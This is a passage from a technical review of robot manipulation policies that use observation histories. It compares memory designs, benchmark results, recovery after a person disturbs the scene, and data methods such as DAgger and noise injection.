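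None of Agarwal and colleagues' trials included a person moving the object during a run. An experimenter could also test this in their simulator by moving the block away from the middle just after the robot has pushed it there. The history would then show a finished push, while the latest frame would show an unfinished one. The robot's next movement would show whether the policy had followed the history or the latest frame.

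## Robot policies pretrained on large datasets

Most of the policies described so far learned one task from at most a few hundred demonstrations. Large robot models train on many tasks before fine-tuning on a particular one. If policies learn history shortcuts because they have too few demonstrations, these models should learn fewer shortcuts.

Pretraining does not remove every shortcut. Xing and colleagues asked three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator. All three instead tried to pick up a can of Coke, a task from a different part of the training data. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), fine-tuned models given altered instructions carried out other tasks from the demonstrations, although they still tracked an object that had been moved. These failures involve the scene and the instruction, so they don't show how pretraining affects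 a policy with a long history.

Pretrained policies with memory differ from small ones in their training data and in how their networks compress the past, and some also train on much longer sequences. Any of these differences could explain a success, so it matters which ones each comparison holds fixed.

### Varied data and pretrained weights

Jang, Yu and colleagues (2025) test the effect of pretraining most directly in *ContextVLA*. They trained several policies on the simulated square task with one frame and with eight. The diffusion policy got much worse with eight frames, but the pretrained models π0 and GR00T N1.5 did not. They then kept the network the same and changed only its starting weights, using a pretrained image encoder, a pretrained vision-language model or a complete pretrained robot policy. The pretrained vision-language model was the main protection against the drop in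 performance.

Only the starting weights differ in this comparison, so the result suggests that pretraining on images and text can help even without robot data. Jang and colleagues attribute the benefit to the model's understanding of time. But pretrained layers might also be less likely to pick up incidental details from a small dataset, and the experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

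They also fine-tuned both models on three real tasks with 50 demonstrations each. Giving the models eight frames instead of one never lowered the rate of full success. For π0, the rate rose from 25% to 55% on moving a cube to another plate and back, and did not change on the other two tasks. For GR00T N1.5, it rose on all three. But these tasks require memory, so the benefit of a history could have hidden some harm.

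Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *MEM*, tested for such harm on tasks that need no memory. They work mostly at the company Physical Intelligence, and added two kinds of memory to its model π0.6. One part of the policy keeps a written summary of the task, and the other controls the arms using recent video:

$$\pi_{\text{HL}}(l_{t+1}, m_{t+1} \mid o_t, m_t, g), \qquad \pi_{\text{LL}}(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-K:t},\, l_{t+1},\, g).$$

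The first part takes the current observation $o_t$, the summary so far $m_t$ and the goal $g$, and outputs an updated summary and the next sub-task $l_{t+1}$, such as picking up a bowl. The second part takes that sub-task and the last few observations, and outputs a chunk of actions. The summary can cover up to 15 minutes of cooking or cleaning, but the video covers much less. The policy received six frames, one second apart, in pretraining, and up to 18 frames covering 54 seconds in later training.

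On tasks such as folding laundry and building cardboard boxes, the policy with video memory did about as well as π0.6 without it. But ten rollouts per task may be too few to detect a moderate drop.

Torne and colleagues did not use past-token prediction or any other objective to prevent causal confusion. They suggest they didn't need one because their training data was large and varied, with demonstrations of differing speed and quality as well as internet videos. This is plausible, but they did not train the same policy on less varied data to test this. The data also included rollouts of earlier policies and human corrections, and these recordings of mistakes and recoveries may have mattered more than the size of the dataset.

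In one of their fine-tuning experiments, when the robot failed to pick up a chopstick or pulled a fridge door the wrong way, a person demonstrated the correction, and the failed attempt stayed in the policy's video memory during training. The policy learned to change its approach after a failure. A policy without memory benefited much less from the same corrections.

Varied data alone did not teach π0.6 to use a history. In another comparison, the researchers took the ordinary π0.6, pretrained on the same varied robot data, and added video memory only during fine-tuning. This policy did substantially worse on memory tasks than one that had memory throughout pretraining. Policies therefore benefit from training on large datasets as sequences, but the comparison does not separate the effect of training on sequences from the effect of having more of them, because the better policy was trained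 with memory on far more data.

### How the network stores the past

Jiang and colleagues compress the past into fast weights, the parameters of small networks that continue to change while the robot works. Their system, RoboTTT, adds one such network to each of the 16 layers that generate actions in GR00T N1.7. From each piece of input the layer computes a key $K_t$, a value $V_t$ and a query $Q_t$. It then takes one step of gradient descent so that the small network $f_W$ maps the key more closely to the value, and uses the updated network to answer the query:

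$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla_W \left\| f_{W_{t-1}}(K_t) - V_t \right\|^2, \qquad O_t = f_{W_t}(Q_t).$$

Suppose the small network is a single number $W$ that multiplies the key, starting at 0, with $K = 1$, $V = 2$ and $\eta = 0.1$. The first update moves $W$ to 0.4. If the same input arrives twice more, $W$ moves to 0.72 and then to 0.976, so each repetition changes the memory less than the one before. This suits robot video because successive frames are nearly identical. The memory also stays the same size, so a decision takes no longer after five minutes than at the start. Ordinary training adjusts how the layer computes keys, values and queries, and the starting value of $W$, so that the memory helps predict the demonstrator's actions.

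The researchers compared RoboTTT with a version that replaced the fast weights with Gated DeltaNet, a memory with a simpler, linear update. Both versions had the same layer placement and number of parameters. The researchers also tested GR00T N1.7 in two versions, one that received only the current frame and one that also received one past frame. The tasks were the toy car, assembling electrical circuits in layouts not seen in training, and a ten-stage toy robot that takes about five minutes to build. The table shows fully successful trials.

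| Policy | Toy car | Circuit | Toy robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTTT | 9 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 2 of 10 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 3 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| GR00T, current frame | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| GR00T, one past frame added | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 10 |

Counting partial progress, the average scores were 79% for RoboTTT, 56% for Gated DeltaNet and 42% for GR00T with the current frame. RoboTTT and Gated DeltaNet differ almost only in how they update their memory, so the gap between their scores is good evidence that the method of compression matters.

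The last two rows show the effect of naive history conditioning on a large pretrained model. On the toy car, adding one past frame lowered the score from 57% to 39.5%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the frame introduced spurious correlations there, but they did not test this directly. On the circuits, the added frame raised full successes from three to eight out of 20, although two equally good policies would differ by at least that much by chance about 15% of the time. Pretraining evidently doesn't guarantee that an added frame is harmless. Like the π0.6 policy that gained its memory late, this one had to learn to use its history mostly during fine-tuning.

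Past actions did not hurt performance when the network had a suitable way to store them. In an earlier version of RoboTTT, the fast weights processed only the robot's joint positions. Processing actions as well raised the toy-car score by a relative 23%, whereas de Haan and colleagues' policies had often done worse when given their previous action.

Simpler compression can also help. Jang and colleagues tested π0 on the same eight frames with and without compression. Averaging the features of the seven past frames into one raised its average success on their real tasks from 47% to 68%. It also cut the time per decision from 227 to 96 milliseconds, and Jang and colleagues think faster reactions explain some of the gain. Torne and colleagues found that their video encoder, which compares each patch of the image with the same patch in earlier frames, worked better than averaging, even when they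 added it only during fine-tuning.

### Memory designs on a common benchmark

To compare more designs, Dai, Fu and colleagues built 16 simulated tasks that require memory (*RoboMME*, 2026). A robot may have to repeat an action a set number of times, find a cube under one of several containers that have swapped places, or copy a movement from a video. Each task has 100 demonstrations, with small errors and recoveries added on purpose. They added 14 memory designs to the pretrained model π0.5, and other groups have since tested their own designs on the same tasks.

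*Dual-Stream Memory for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a one-token summary of the past with selected frames. Yin and colleagues instead give a vision-language model up to 120 frames from the last minute as ordinary video with timestamps. The table gives average success in percent.

| Policy | What it receives from the past | Success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Nothing | 17.9 |
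| π0.5 with past actions | Its recent actions | 19.7 |
| NativeMEM, as tested by Wang and colleagues | Learned memory tokens | 20.5 |
| Test-time training, best of three versions | Fast weights | 22.4 |
| Sampled frames, best of three versions | Features from evenly spaced frames | 44.5 |
| Dual-stream memory | Summary and selected frames | 49.2 |
| SimpleMemVLA (Yin and colleagues) | Up to a minute of video | 88.3 |

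People reached 90.5%, but they only chose the next step and left the movements to a planner.

Most of the weaker policies' failures seem to be failures of memory. When π0.5 received the correct next sub-task and its location from the simulator, it succeeded 84.1% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues found the reverse with scarce data, where policies remembered the correct side but could not finish the pushes. Peg insertion was an exception, as π0.5 succeeded only 15.6% of the time even when it received the correct sub-task.

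Differences in training may explain why the low score for fast weights appears to contradict RoboTTT. Dai and colleagues added the fast weights only when fine-tuning, without pretraining them on sequences. They also used batches of 16 examples instead of 64 for the same number of steps, so these policies trained on a quarter as much data as those with sampled frames. They suspect that shallow memory layers and the lack of pretraining made training unstable.

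Their comparison of ways to use sampled frames is fairer because the data, training and memory size were the same. The success rate was 30.7% when the frames' features joined the policy's ordinary input, 36.3% when a separate module processed them, and 44.5% when the features adjusted the part of the policy that generates actions. How the same history enters the network can therefore make a large difference to success.

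Yin and colleagues made a similar comparison within their own system, using the same pretrained model, demonstrations and sub-task labels. Replacing the video with eight evenly spaced frames lowered success from 88.3% to 31.5%, and compressing it into 64 tokens lowered it to 22.6%. A continually updated memory reached 20.6%. The pretrained model and the data can't explain these gaps, but the alternatives were fairly weak versions of these methods. For instance, the eight frames had no order or timestamps, and training adjusted the updated memory over only four decisions at a time.

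SimpleMemVLA keeps the whole video, but it first writes a sentence describing the current sub-task, and the part that generates actions receives the past only through the internal features of that sentence. It is therefore not an example of naive history conditioning. To train this step, another model labelled the demonstrations with sub-tasks. The policy scored 97.5% on the ordinary LIBERO tasks, matching the best published average in the paper's comparison. This suggests that the history did little harm, though a version of the same policy without history would have been a better comparison.

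Wang and colleagues trained their summary partly to predict how far the task had progressed, then froze it before training the policy. Adding this summary to sampled frames raised success on counting tasks from 65% to 72%. Mark and colleagues found that a progress loss ruined their password policy, so it may matter that Wang and colleagues used theirs to shape a separate memory and not the features the policy uses for everything else. The 65% baseline came from the original benchmark, which averaged saved versions differently, so a small part of the gain could be an artefact.

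### Longer training sequences

RoboTTT varied how much history the policy received in pretraining, from 128 time steps to 8,000, then fine-tuned every version the same way with histories of 1,000 steps. The average score on the three assembly tasks rose from 43.9% with 1,000 steps of history in pretraining to 71.5% with 8,000. Gated DeltaNet showed no such trend.

Jiang and colleagues kept the number of updates at 30,000, but longer sequences could put more data in each update. A batch held 64 sequences at lengths up to 4,000 time steps and 16 above that, so one update covered at most 64,000 time steps at a length of 1,000, 256,000 at 4,000 and 128,000 at 8,000. The comparison between 1,000 and 8,000 therefore confounds sequence length with the amount of data. But the score still rose from 4,000 to 8,000, even though the maximum amount of data per update halved, so more data is unlikely to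 be the whole explanation.

RoboTTT's gain came from combining fast weights with long sequences. The same increase in sequence length and data did not produce this gain in Gated DeltaNet, whose memory could not make use of it. Fast weights were not enough by themselves either. With 1,000 steps of pretraining context, RoboTTT scored slightly below GR00T with one added frame, which reached 45.6%.

Jiang and colleagues argue that length matters because a memory trained on short sequences has to keep updating for much longer than it did in pretraining. At 30 steps a second, 1,000 steps last about 33 seconds, while the tasks take one to five minutes. Training on longer sequences reduces this form of covariate shift, which could raise the score even if the policy relied on as many spurious features as before. To separate the effect of length from that of the amount of data, the researchers could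 train the 1,000-step version on as many time steps as the 8,000-step one.

### Whether the shortcuts are gone

Some of the old problems persist in pretrained models, and high scores on memory tasks do not show that a policy has stopped using shortcuts. MEM did much worse when Torne and colleagues gave it a plain list of all its past sub-tasks instead of a summary. Each sub-task usually appeared once in the demonstrations, but when the robot kept missing a bowl, the list filled up with repeated attempts to pick it up. The summary avoided this by recording the pickup only after it succeeded. Large-scale pretraining had not made the policy robust to an unfamiliar history, at least in written form.

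Histories can still hurt performance on individual tasks. In Wang and colleagues' tests, NativeMEM did worse than π0.5 without memory on six of the 16 RoboMME tasks. When the robot had to pick up and place a cube a given number of times, NativeMEM succeeded in 24% of trials, compared with 43% for π0.5.

Yin and colleagues tested more directly what their policy uses from its history by editing only the past video, keeping the current image and the robot's position fixed. When they hid one completed pick-and-place movement, the policy's count fell by exactly one and it made an extra pick. Hiding a stretch of video without such a movement changed nothing. A policy that only tracked elapsed time would not have responded this way. In another task, a red block disappeared under a cover. When they replaced that moment with video of the block going under a different cover, the robot reached for the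 cover in the new video.

These are individual cases, but they are better evidence that the policy was using the right events than a benchmark score would be. But in each case, the current image was consistent with both the original and the edited past, so following the history was correct. Removing the toy car's roof is a harder test because the history and the current image then conflict.

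## Trials in which a person disturbs the scene

When a person undoes something a robot has just done, the robot's history and its current image imply different next actions. Researchers have run one such case, the toy car's missing roof, as a trial. The predictions that follow for each kind of policy come from reasoning about the mechanism, and the trials contradict some of them.

### One disturbance, step by step

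In the demonstrations, the robot puts the roof on the car, picks up the drill, tightens the roof screw, turns the car over and fits a wheel. Suppose nobody interferes in any of them, but in a rollout a person lifts the roof off as soon as the robot has placed it and puts it back on the table.

1. The robot finishes its current chunk. With 16 actions at 30 a second, this takes up to half a second, during which the robot cannot react.
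2. The next image shows a car without a roof. Every demonstration contains similar images from before the robot fitted the roof, and the demonstrator's next action was to pick the roof up. A single-frame policy should therefore do the same. The match is not exact, because the arms are in a different position and the roof may be too.
3. A policy with a history receives the same image together with frames of the roof being fitted. No demonstration contains this combination. Whenever the history showed the fitting, the car had a roof and the demonstrator reached for the drill. Training has not settled whether the policy should follow the image or the history here. If it follows the history, it reaches for the drill, which is a shortcut action.
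4. The conflict lasts as long as the fitting stays in the history. Sixteen consecutive frames cover about half a second, so they soon all show a bare car. But by then the robot may be holding the drill over a car without a roof. No demonstration shows that either, so even a single-frame policy would have no recorded action to follow.

If this reasoning is right, single-frame policies should recover most often and policies that remember the whole run least often. Adding recordings of people removing the roof to the training data would change this prediction, because they would pair the missing combination with a correct action.

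### Recoveries on the toy car

Jiang and colleagues ran this test with the roof and with a tire. After the robot fitted the part, a person removed it, and the trial counted as a recovery if the robot fitted it again. The table adds 95% Wilson intervals, which show the range of true recovery rates consistent with each count.

| Policy | Roof refitted | 95% interval | Tire refitted | 95% interval |
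|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTTT | 15 of 20 | 53–89% | 18 of 20 | 70–97% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 13 of 20 | 43–82% | 18 of 20 | 70–97% |
| GR00T, current frame | 10 of 20 | 30–70% | 11 of 20 | 34–74% |
| GR00T, one past frame added | 3 of 20 | 5–36% | 5 of 20 | 11–47% |

Twenty trials are too few to separate RoboTTT from single-frame GR00T on the roof alone. Over both parts, RoboTTT recovered in 33 of 40 trials and single-frame GR00T in 21, a difference of 30 percentage points with an interval of 9 to 47. Adding one past frame to GR00T cut its recoveries from 21 to 8, a drop of 33 points with an interval of 11 to 50. Gated DeltaNet recovered in 31 trials, and these results are not enough to distinguish it from RoboTTT. The intervals account only for chance variation between trials. Each row appears to come from a single trained policy, and another training run might do better or worse.

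The two policies whose history covers the whole run recovered most often, which is the opposite of what the earlier argument implies. The training data probably explains this. All four policies also learned from the 30 minutes of disturbance recordings, so their training data included cases where the history shows a fitted roof and the current image shows a bare car. These recordings were a small addition to the eight hours of ordinary ones for this task. If the disturbance recordings were full two-minute episodes, there were about 15 of them, compared with 240 ordinary ones.

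Memory seems to help with recovery itself, at least when the training data includes disturbances. Gated DeltaNet, which has a long memory, and single-frame GR00T each completed the undisturbed toy car in 3 of 20 trials, but Gated DeltaNet recovered in 31 trials and GR00T in 21. RoboTTT also has a long memory, but it may recover more often simply because it is better at fitting parts, since it did best on the undisturbed task.

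The last row is the closest these trials come to testing naive history conditioning, because the two versions of GR00T differ mainly by one input frame. We would expect this drop if the extra frame encouraged a shortcut. However, the extra frame also lowered GR00T's score on the undisturbed toy car, so this policy may have been worse at fitting the roof whether or not the scene was disturbed. Jiang and colleagues counted successful refits but did not break down the failures, so a robot that reached for the drill, one that froze and one that tried to refit the roof but dropped it would all count the same.

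One extra frame is also not a long history, and it is puzzling that the policy with the shortest history did worst. By step 4 above, the extra frame should stop conflicting with the present one as soon as both show a bare car. All of these policies started from a large pretrained model and had hours of recordings for the task, so none learned from a tiny dataset. The trials show that history can help or hurt recovery depending on how the policy receives it, but they don't cleanly test long histories with few demonstrations.

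### Changing the history and corrupting the present

In a simulator, an experimenter can change the history without changing the scene, which makes the test more controlled. In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) did this with a robot that had to return a block to the tray it came from. At a chosen moment in each run, they replaced the policy's stored history with one from another run, in which the block had come from a different tray. The current image, the robot's position and the instruction stayed the same.

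The researchers tested two policies, Mem-0 and BridgeVLA++, on matched pairs of runs. When they rebuilt each run's own history as a check, the policies succeeded in 47 and 48 of 48 continuations. When they used the history of the other run in the pair, neither policy succeeded, and all 96 continuations went to the tray in the false history. The continuations came from 12 pairs for one policy and 24 for the other, so there were fewer independent cases than continuations.

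Both candidate trays were empty, so the current image could not have corrected these policies. A missing roof, by contrast, is visible, so a policy could use the current image to overrule its history. The tray result shows that a false history can fully redirect a policy when the current image does not contradict it, but it does not show what happens when there is a visible contradiction, such as a missing roof.

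On a real two-armed robot, a retrained version of Mem-0 depended much less on its history. Swapping histories changed its joint commands by 0.0076 radians on average, while changing only the random seed changed them by 0.0674 radians. In 16 matched comparisons, the direction of movement followed the swapped history three times, changed the opposite way three times and did not change nine times. A method that isolates the effect of history in simulation may be hard to use on hardware, where other variation is larger.

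Zhang and colleagues also found that a change in action can be misleading. In a task where the robot swaps two blocks between trays, changing the history altered the policy's action in all 24 pairs but never its choice of tray. Similarly, a robot may hesitate after someone removes the roof without detecting that the roof is gone, so whether it refits the roof is a better measure.

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DSSP*, made the opposite change and corrupted the policy's most recent inputs. Their policy compresses everything the robot has observed into one list of numbers, using a state space model, a network that updates a fixed-size memory at each step. An extra loss trains this memory to help predict the next state. The policy also receives the three most recent states directly, and the researchers tested its robustness by adding random noise to those states on six simulated tasks.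 The table gives success rates in percent. DP3 is a diffusion policy that uses 3D points instead of ordinary images and has no long history.

| Policy | No noise | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.10 | Noise 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP3 | 58.7 | 43.0 | 15.8 | 3.2 |
| DSSP, short history | 60.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 11.3 |
| DSSP, full history | 71.3 | 52.3 | 37.0 | 20.8 |

With the most noise, the full-history policy kept 29% of its original success rate and DP3 kept 5%. This is good evidence that DSSP uses its older observations, but poor evidence about how it handles a person disturbing the scene. Noise makes the current observations unreliable while the older ones stay correct, so a policy that relied heavily on its history would do well. The same policy would do badly when a person removes a roof, because its older observations would then be outdated.

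DSSP's real-robot trials had no disturbances. They covered three tasks that require memory, with 50 demonstrations each. DSSP succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 30% for DP3. The largest gain was on tapping a target exactly three times, where success rose from 15% to 85%.

Guan and colleagues also prove a result that seems to settle the matter in favour of history. Let $\mathcal{L}^*(O)$ be the lowest training loss a diffusion policy can reach from the current observation, and $\mathcal{L}^*(H)$ the lowest it can reach from the full history. Then

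$$\mathcal{L}^*(O) - \mathcal{L}^*(H) = \mathbb{E}\left[\|f^*_H - f^*_O\|^2\right] \ge 0,$$

where $f^*_H$ and $f^*_O$ are the best possible noise predictions in the two cases. History can never raise the lowest achievable loss, and it lowers the loss whenever it contains further information about the demonstrator's action. But this loss measures prediction on the demonstrator's own states, and copying the last action can lower it too. Guan and colleagues note that the result guarantees neither lower error with limited data nor better performance once the policy acts.

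### Other trials with disturbed scenes

As early as 2023, Chi and colleagues tested a two-frame policy by having someone move the T-shaped block, both during the push and after the robot had finished, and wave a hand in front of the camera. The policy handled each disturbance, but they reported no success rates, and the slowly moved cup showed that a policy can follow a recorded path even as the scene changes.

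*PRTS* (2026) goes further, with a person repeatedly moving or removing objects after the robot has started on them. In one assembly task, the robot grasped and placed a gear again after apparently finishing. The paper reports consistent recovery over roughly five trials per task, but even five successes out of five would be consistent with a true recovery rate as low as 57%. These trials show that a current policy can pass this kind of test, but they don't compare policies with and without a history.

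In *Imagining Recovery* (2026), a fine-tuned vision-language-action model worked well in undisturbed scenes but succeeded in only 21 of 100 disturbed real-robot episodes. Another 21 ended in a collision or an emergency stop, as the robot carried out a plan that no longer fitted the scene. Wrapping the same frozen model in a recovery method called CoRe raised successes to 90, so the model probably already had most of the skills it needed but failed to apply them to the new situation. The comparison does not show whether the outdated plan came from the current action chunk or from a remembered history.

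*CarryOn* (2026) reports a similar gap when someone removes an object. The policy alone recovered in 3 of 20 trials, a basic version of the recovery system in 9, and the full version in 18. But the full version could try three times, and the basic one only once. At the basic version's success rate of 45%, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 83% of the time, so repeated attempts could account for most of the improvement from 9 to 18.

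A robot could also record past events separately from the facts it currently treats as true, as Senthilkumaran, Wickramarachchi and colleagues (2026) propose in *REMM*. Their system supervises a frozen vision-language-action model and gives it one short instruction at a time. It never deletes an event from its record, but it keeps a second list of facts that the evidence still supports, with links between them. In the toy car task, the record would always show that the robot had fitted the roof. When the cameras showed a bare car, the system would withdraw the fact that the roof was on, and therefore also the conclusion that the roof stage was complete. It would then queue an instruction to refit the roof.

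The system changes a stored fact only after two agreeing observations, each with a confidence of at least 0.8. It does not withdraw a fact just because it fails to detect an object, since the object might be hidden. It makes corrections only between instructions, so if someone removed the roof while the robot was picking up the drill, the robot would finish picking up the drill before the system made a correction.

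On tasks in which a person moved objects that the robot had already dealt with, the system averaged 91% progress, compared with 57% for the best baseline. Across all the physical tasks, including some that test only memory, it completed 10 of 17 runs, two of them with an operator's help. An adapted version of another memory system completed 2 of 16, and the model alone completed none of 18. Senthilkumaran and colleagues caution that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the links between facts, because their system also performs extra checks and often continued runs that a baseline would have ended early. A person also has to specify for each task which facts depend on which, so the designer supplies much of what a network with naive history conditioning has to learn.

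### Adding mistakes and disturbances to the data

Researchers can also change the training data, so that mistakes and disturbances are no longer unfamiliar. The classic method is DAgger, which works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act and record what it observes.
3. Ask the demonstrator for the correct action in each recorded situation.
4. Add these examples to the dataset, train again and repeat.

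Robot laboratories usually change the third step, because labelling thousands of images with arm movements is impractical. Instead, an operator watches the robot and takes over when it makes a mistake. The recordings show how to recover from the errors that this policy makes.

Noise injection produces similar recordings of small errors and their corrections without running the policy. In *DART*, a 2017 method by Laskey and colleagues, the computer adds random disturbances to the demonstrator's commands, so the arm keeps drifting off course and the demonstrator keeps correcting it.

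Neither method alone prepares the policy for the missing roof. *Static In, Dynamic Out* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that both deal with errors the robot causes, but an object can also move when the robot has made no mistake. An operator could use DAgger for such cases, but only if someone disturbed the scene while the policy was running.

Their own method, SIDO, creates artificial examples of moving objects from demonstrations in which the objects stood still. The policy receives the object's position as a separate input. SIDO changes this position by a random displacement $\delta$ and shifts the recorded arm movements to match:

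$$a'_j = a_j + \delta\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{j}{n-1}\right), \qquad j = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$$

Here $a_j$ is the recorded action at position $j$ in the chunk, $a'_j$ is the shifted one, and $n$ is the number of actions the robot executes before it plans again. With $n = 5$ and a displacement of 4 cm, the first five actions shift by 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 cm, and any later actions in the chunk shift by 4 cm. The gripper then reaches the same position relative to the object as in the demonstration. Some examples stay unchanged so that the policy can still handle stationary objects.

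When the robot runs, a separate program estimates where the object will be at the end of the chunk. The simplest version uses the object's last three positions. The policy therefore gets information only about the object's past motion, so it has little opportunity to copy the arm's earlier movements.

The researchers tested SIDO on two real tasks with 22 to 64 demonstrations per condition. The robot had to pick up a capsule in one task and a peach from a small tree in the other, while a machine moved the capsule or the tree at about 1.5 cm per second. The table gives success rates in percent, with 20 trials per entry.

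| Policy | Capsule, x-axis | Capsule, y-axis | Capsule, random path | Peach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images only, object still | 90 | 85 | 80 | 65 |
| Images only, object moving | 10 | 35 | 15 | 30 |
| Object's current position added, moving | 35 | 50 | 20 | 45 |
| SIDO, moving | 55 | 65 | 25 | 60 |

Even slow movement sharply lowered the success of a policy trained only on still objects. SIDO did best in every condition with movement, succeeding in 41 of 80 trials, compared with 30 for the policy that received the current position. The 14-point difference has an interval from −2 to 28, so it could be due to chance. Some simulated results were much clearer; on one stacking task, for example, success rose from 3 to 18 out of 20. But SIDO lowered success on a precise mug task when Shin and colleagues applied it to another type of diffusion policy.

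SIDO displaces objects only before the robot grasps them, so it does not create examples of undone work. To create them with a similar edit, a researcher could take the moment just before a demonstrator picks up the roof, keep the image and the action, and replace the history with frames recorded after the roof was on. The resulting example would pair a history showing a fitted roof and a current image of a bare car with the correct action, without anyone having to remove a roof. The policy might learn to recognise the sudden jump between the history and the present instead of the missing roof, so this would need testing against real disturbances.

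### Using failures as context

Policies with a history can also learn from the robot's mistakes. In standard DAgger, as Jiang and colleagues describe it, training uses the operator's corrections and discards the robot's faulty actions before them. A policy trained this way learns the corrections without the mistakes that prompted them.

DAgger Distillation keeps both. The whole recording, mistakes included, updates the policy's memory, but the policy learns to imitate only the corrections. If $\ell_t$ is the prediction error at step $t$ and $W_{t-1}$ the memory at that point, the training loss is in effect

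$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t m_t\,\ell_t(W_{t-1}),$$

with $m_t = 1$ when the operator is in control and 0 when the robot is. Suppose the drill misses the roof screw at step 100 and the operator takes over at step 130. The miss enters the memory, but the policy never learns to reproduce it. From step 130 onwards, the policy learns which movements should follow a miss.

On the toy car, the researchers collected 100 such recordings, half with RoboTTT in control and half with single-frame GR00T. Standard DAgger improved scores by 9% on average across all four policies. DAgger Distillation works only for the two policies with a long memory, and it improved their scores by 33% on average, compared with 13% for standard DAgger on the same two. With DAgger Distillation, RoboTTT gained 36% and Gated DeltaNet 29%. None of the recordings showed Gated DeltaNet's own mistakes, so the other policies' mistakes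 were evidently similar enough to help.

Single-frame GR00T scored 57% whether it was trained to imitate the full recordings, including the robot's faulty actions, or only the corrections. The faulty actions were of no use as examples to imitate, but they helped a policy that could keep them in its context. Most of the improvement seemed to come from recovering after errors. In one run, RoboTTT missed the roof screw twice, raised the arm each time and hit it on the third attempt. MEM reports a similar result from keeping failed attempts in its policy's video memory.

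This casts doubt on whether unfamiliar histories are best removed or compressed. Mark and colleagues reduce a history to a few key events so that failed attempts make little difference to what the policy receives, which requires no extra recordings. DAgger Distillation keeps the failed attempts and supplies the correct response, which can teach a robot to change its behaviour after a failure.

Jiang and colleagues did not compare roof and tire recoveries with and without this training, but the method should extend to them fairly directly. Someone would remove the roof during a rollout, the robot might reach for the drill, and the operator would take over and refit the roof. The memory would then contain the fitting, the removal and the wrong action, but the policy would learn only the refitting.

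### The experiment still missing

No study found so far varies all three of the number of demonstrations, the history length and whether the scene is disturbed. Agarwal and colleagues varied the first two in undisturbed scenes. Jiang and colleagues disturbed the scene but used one dataset and gave every policy the disturbance recordings. The claim that a long history makes a policy trained on few demonstrations fail when someone moves something therefore combines results from different experiments.

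A direct test could use a task that needs no memory, such as pushing the T-shaped block, so that single-frame policies have a fair chance. Covering three dataset sizes and three history lengths, with and without disturbances in the training data, would take 18 policies. Each would face the same disturbance, such as someone moving the block just after the robot finished pushing it. Detecting a difference between recovery rates of 50% and 75% with 80% probability takes about 58 trials per policy, nearly three times as many as Jiang and colleagues ran for each part. That makes 1,044 trials, or about 35 hours of robot time at two minutes each, without repeating any training runs. A simulator could run all the trials without using robot time and repeat the disturbance exactly for every policy.
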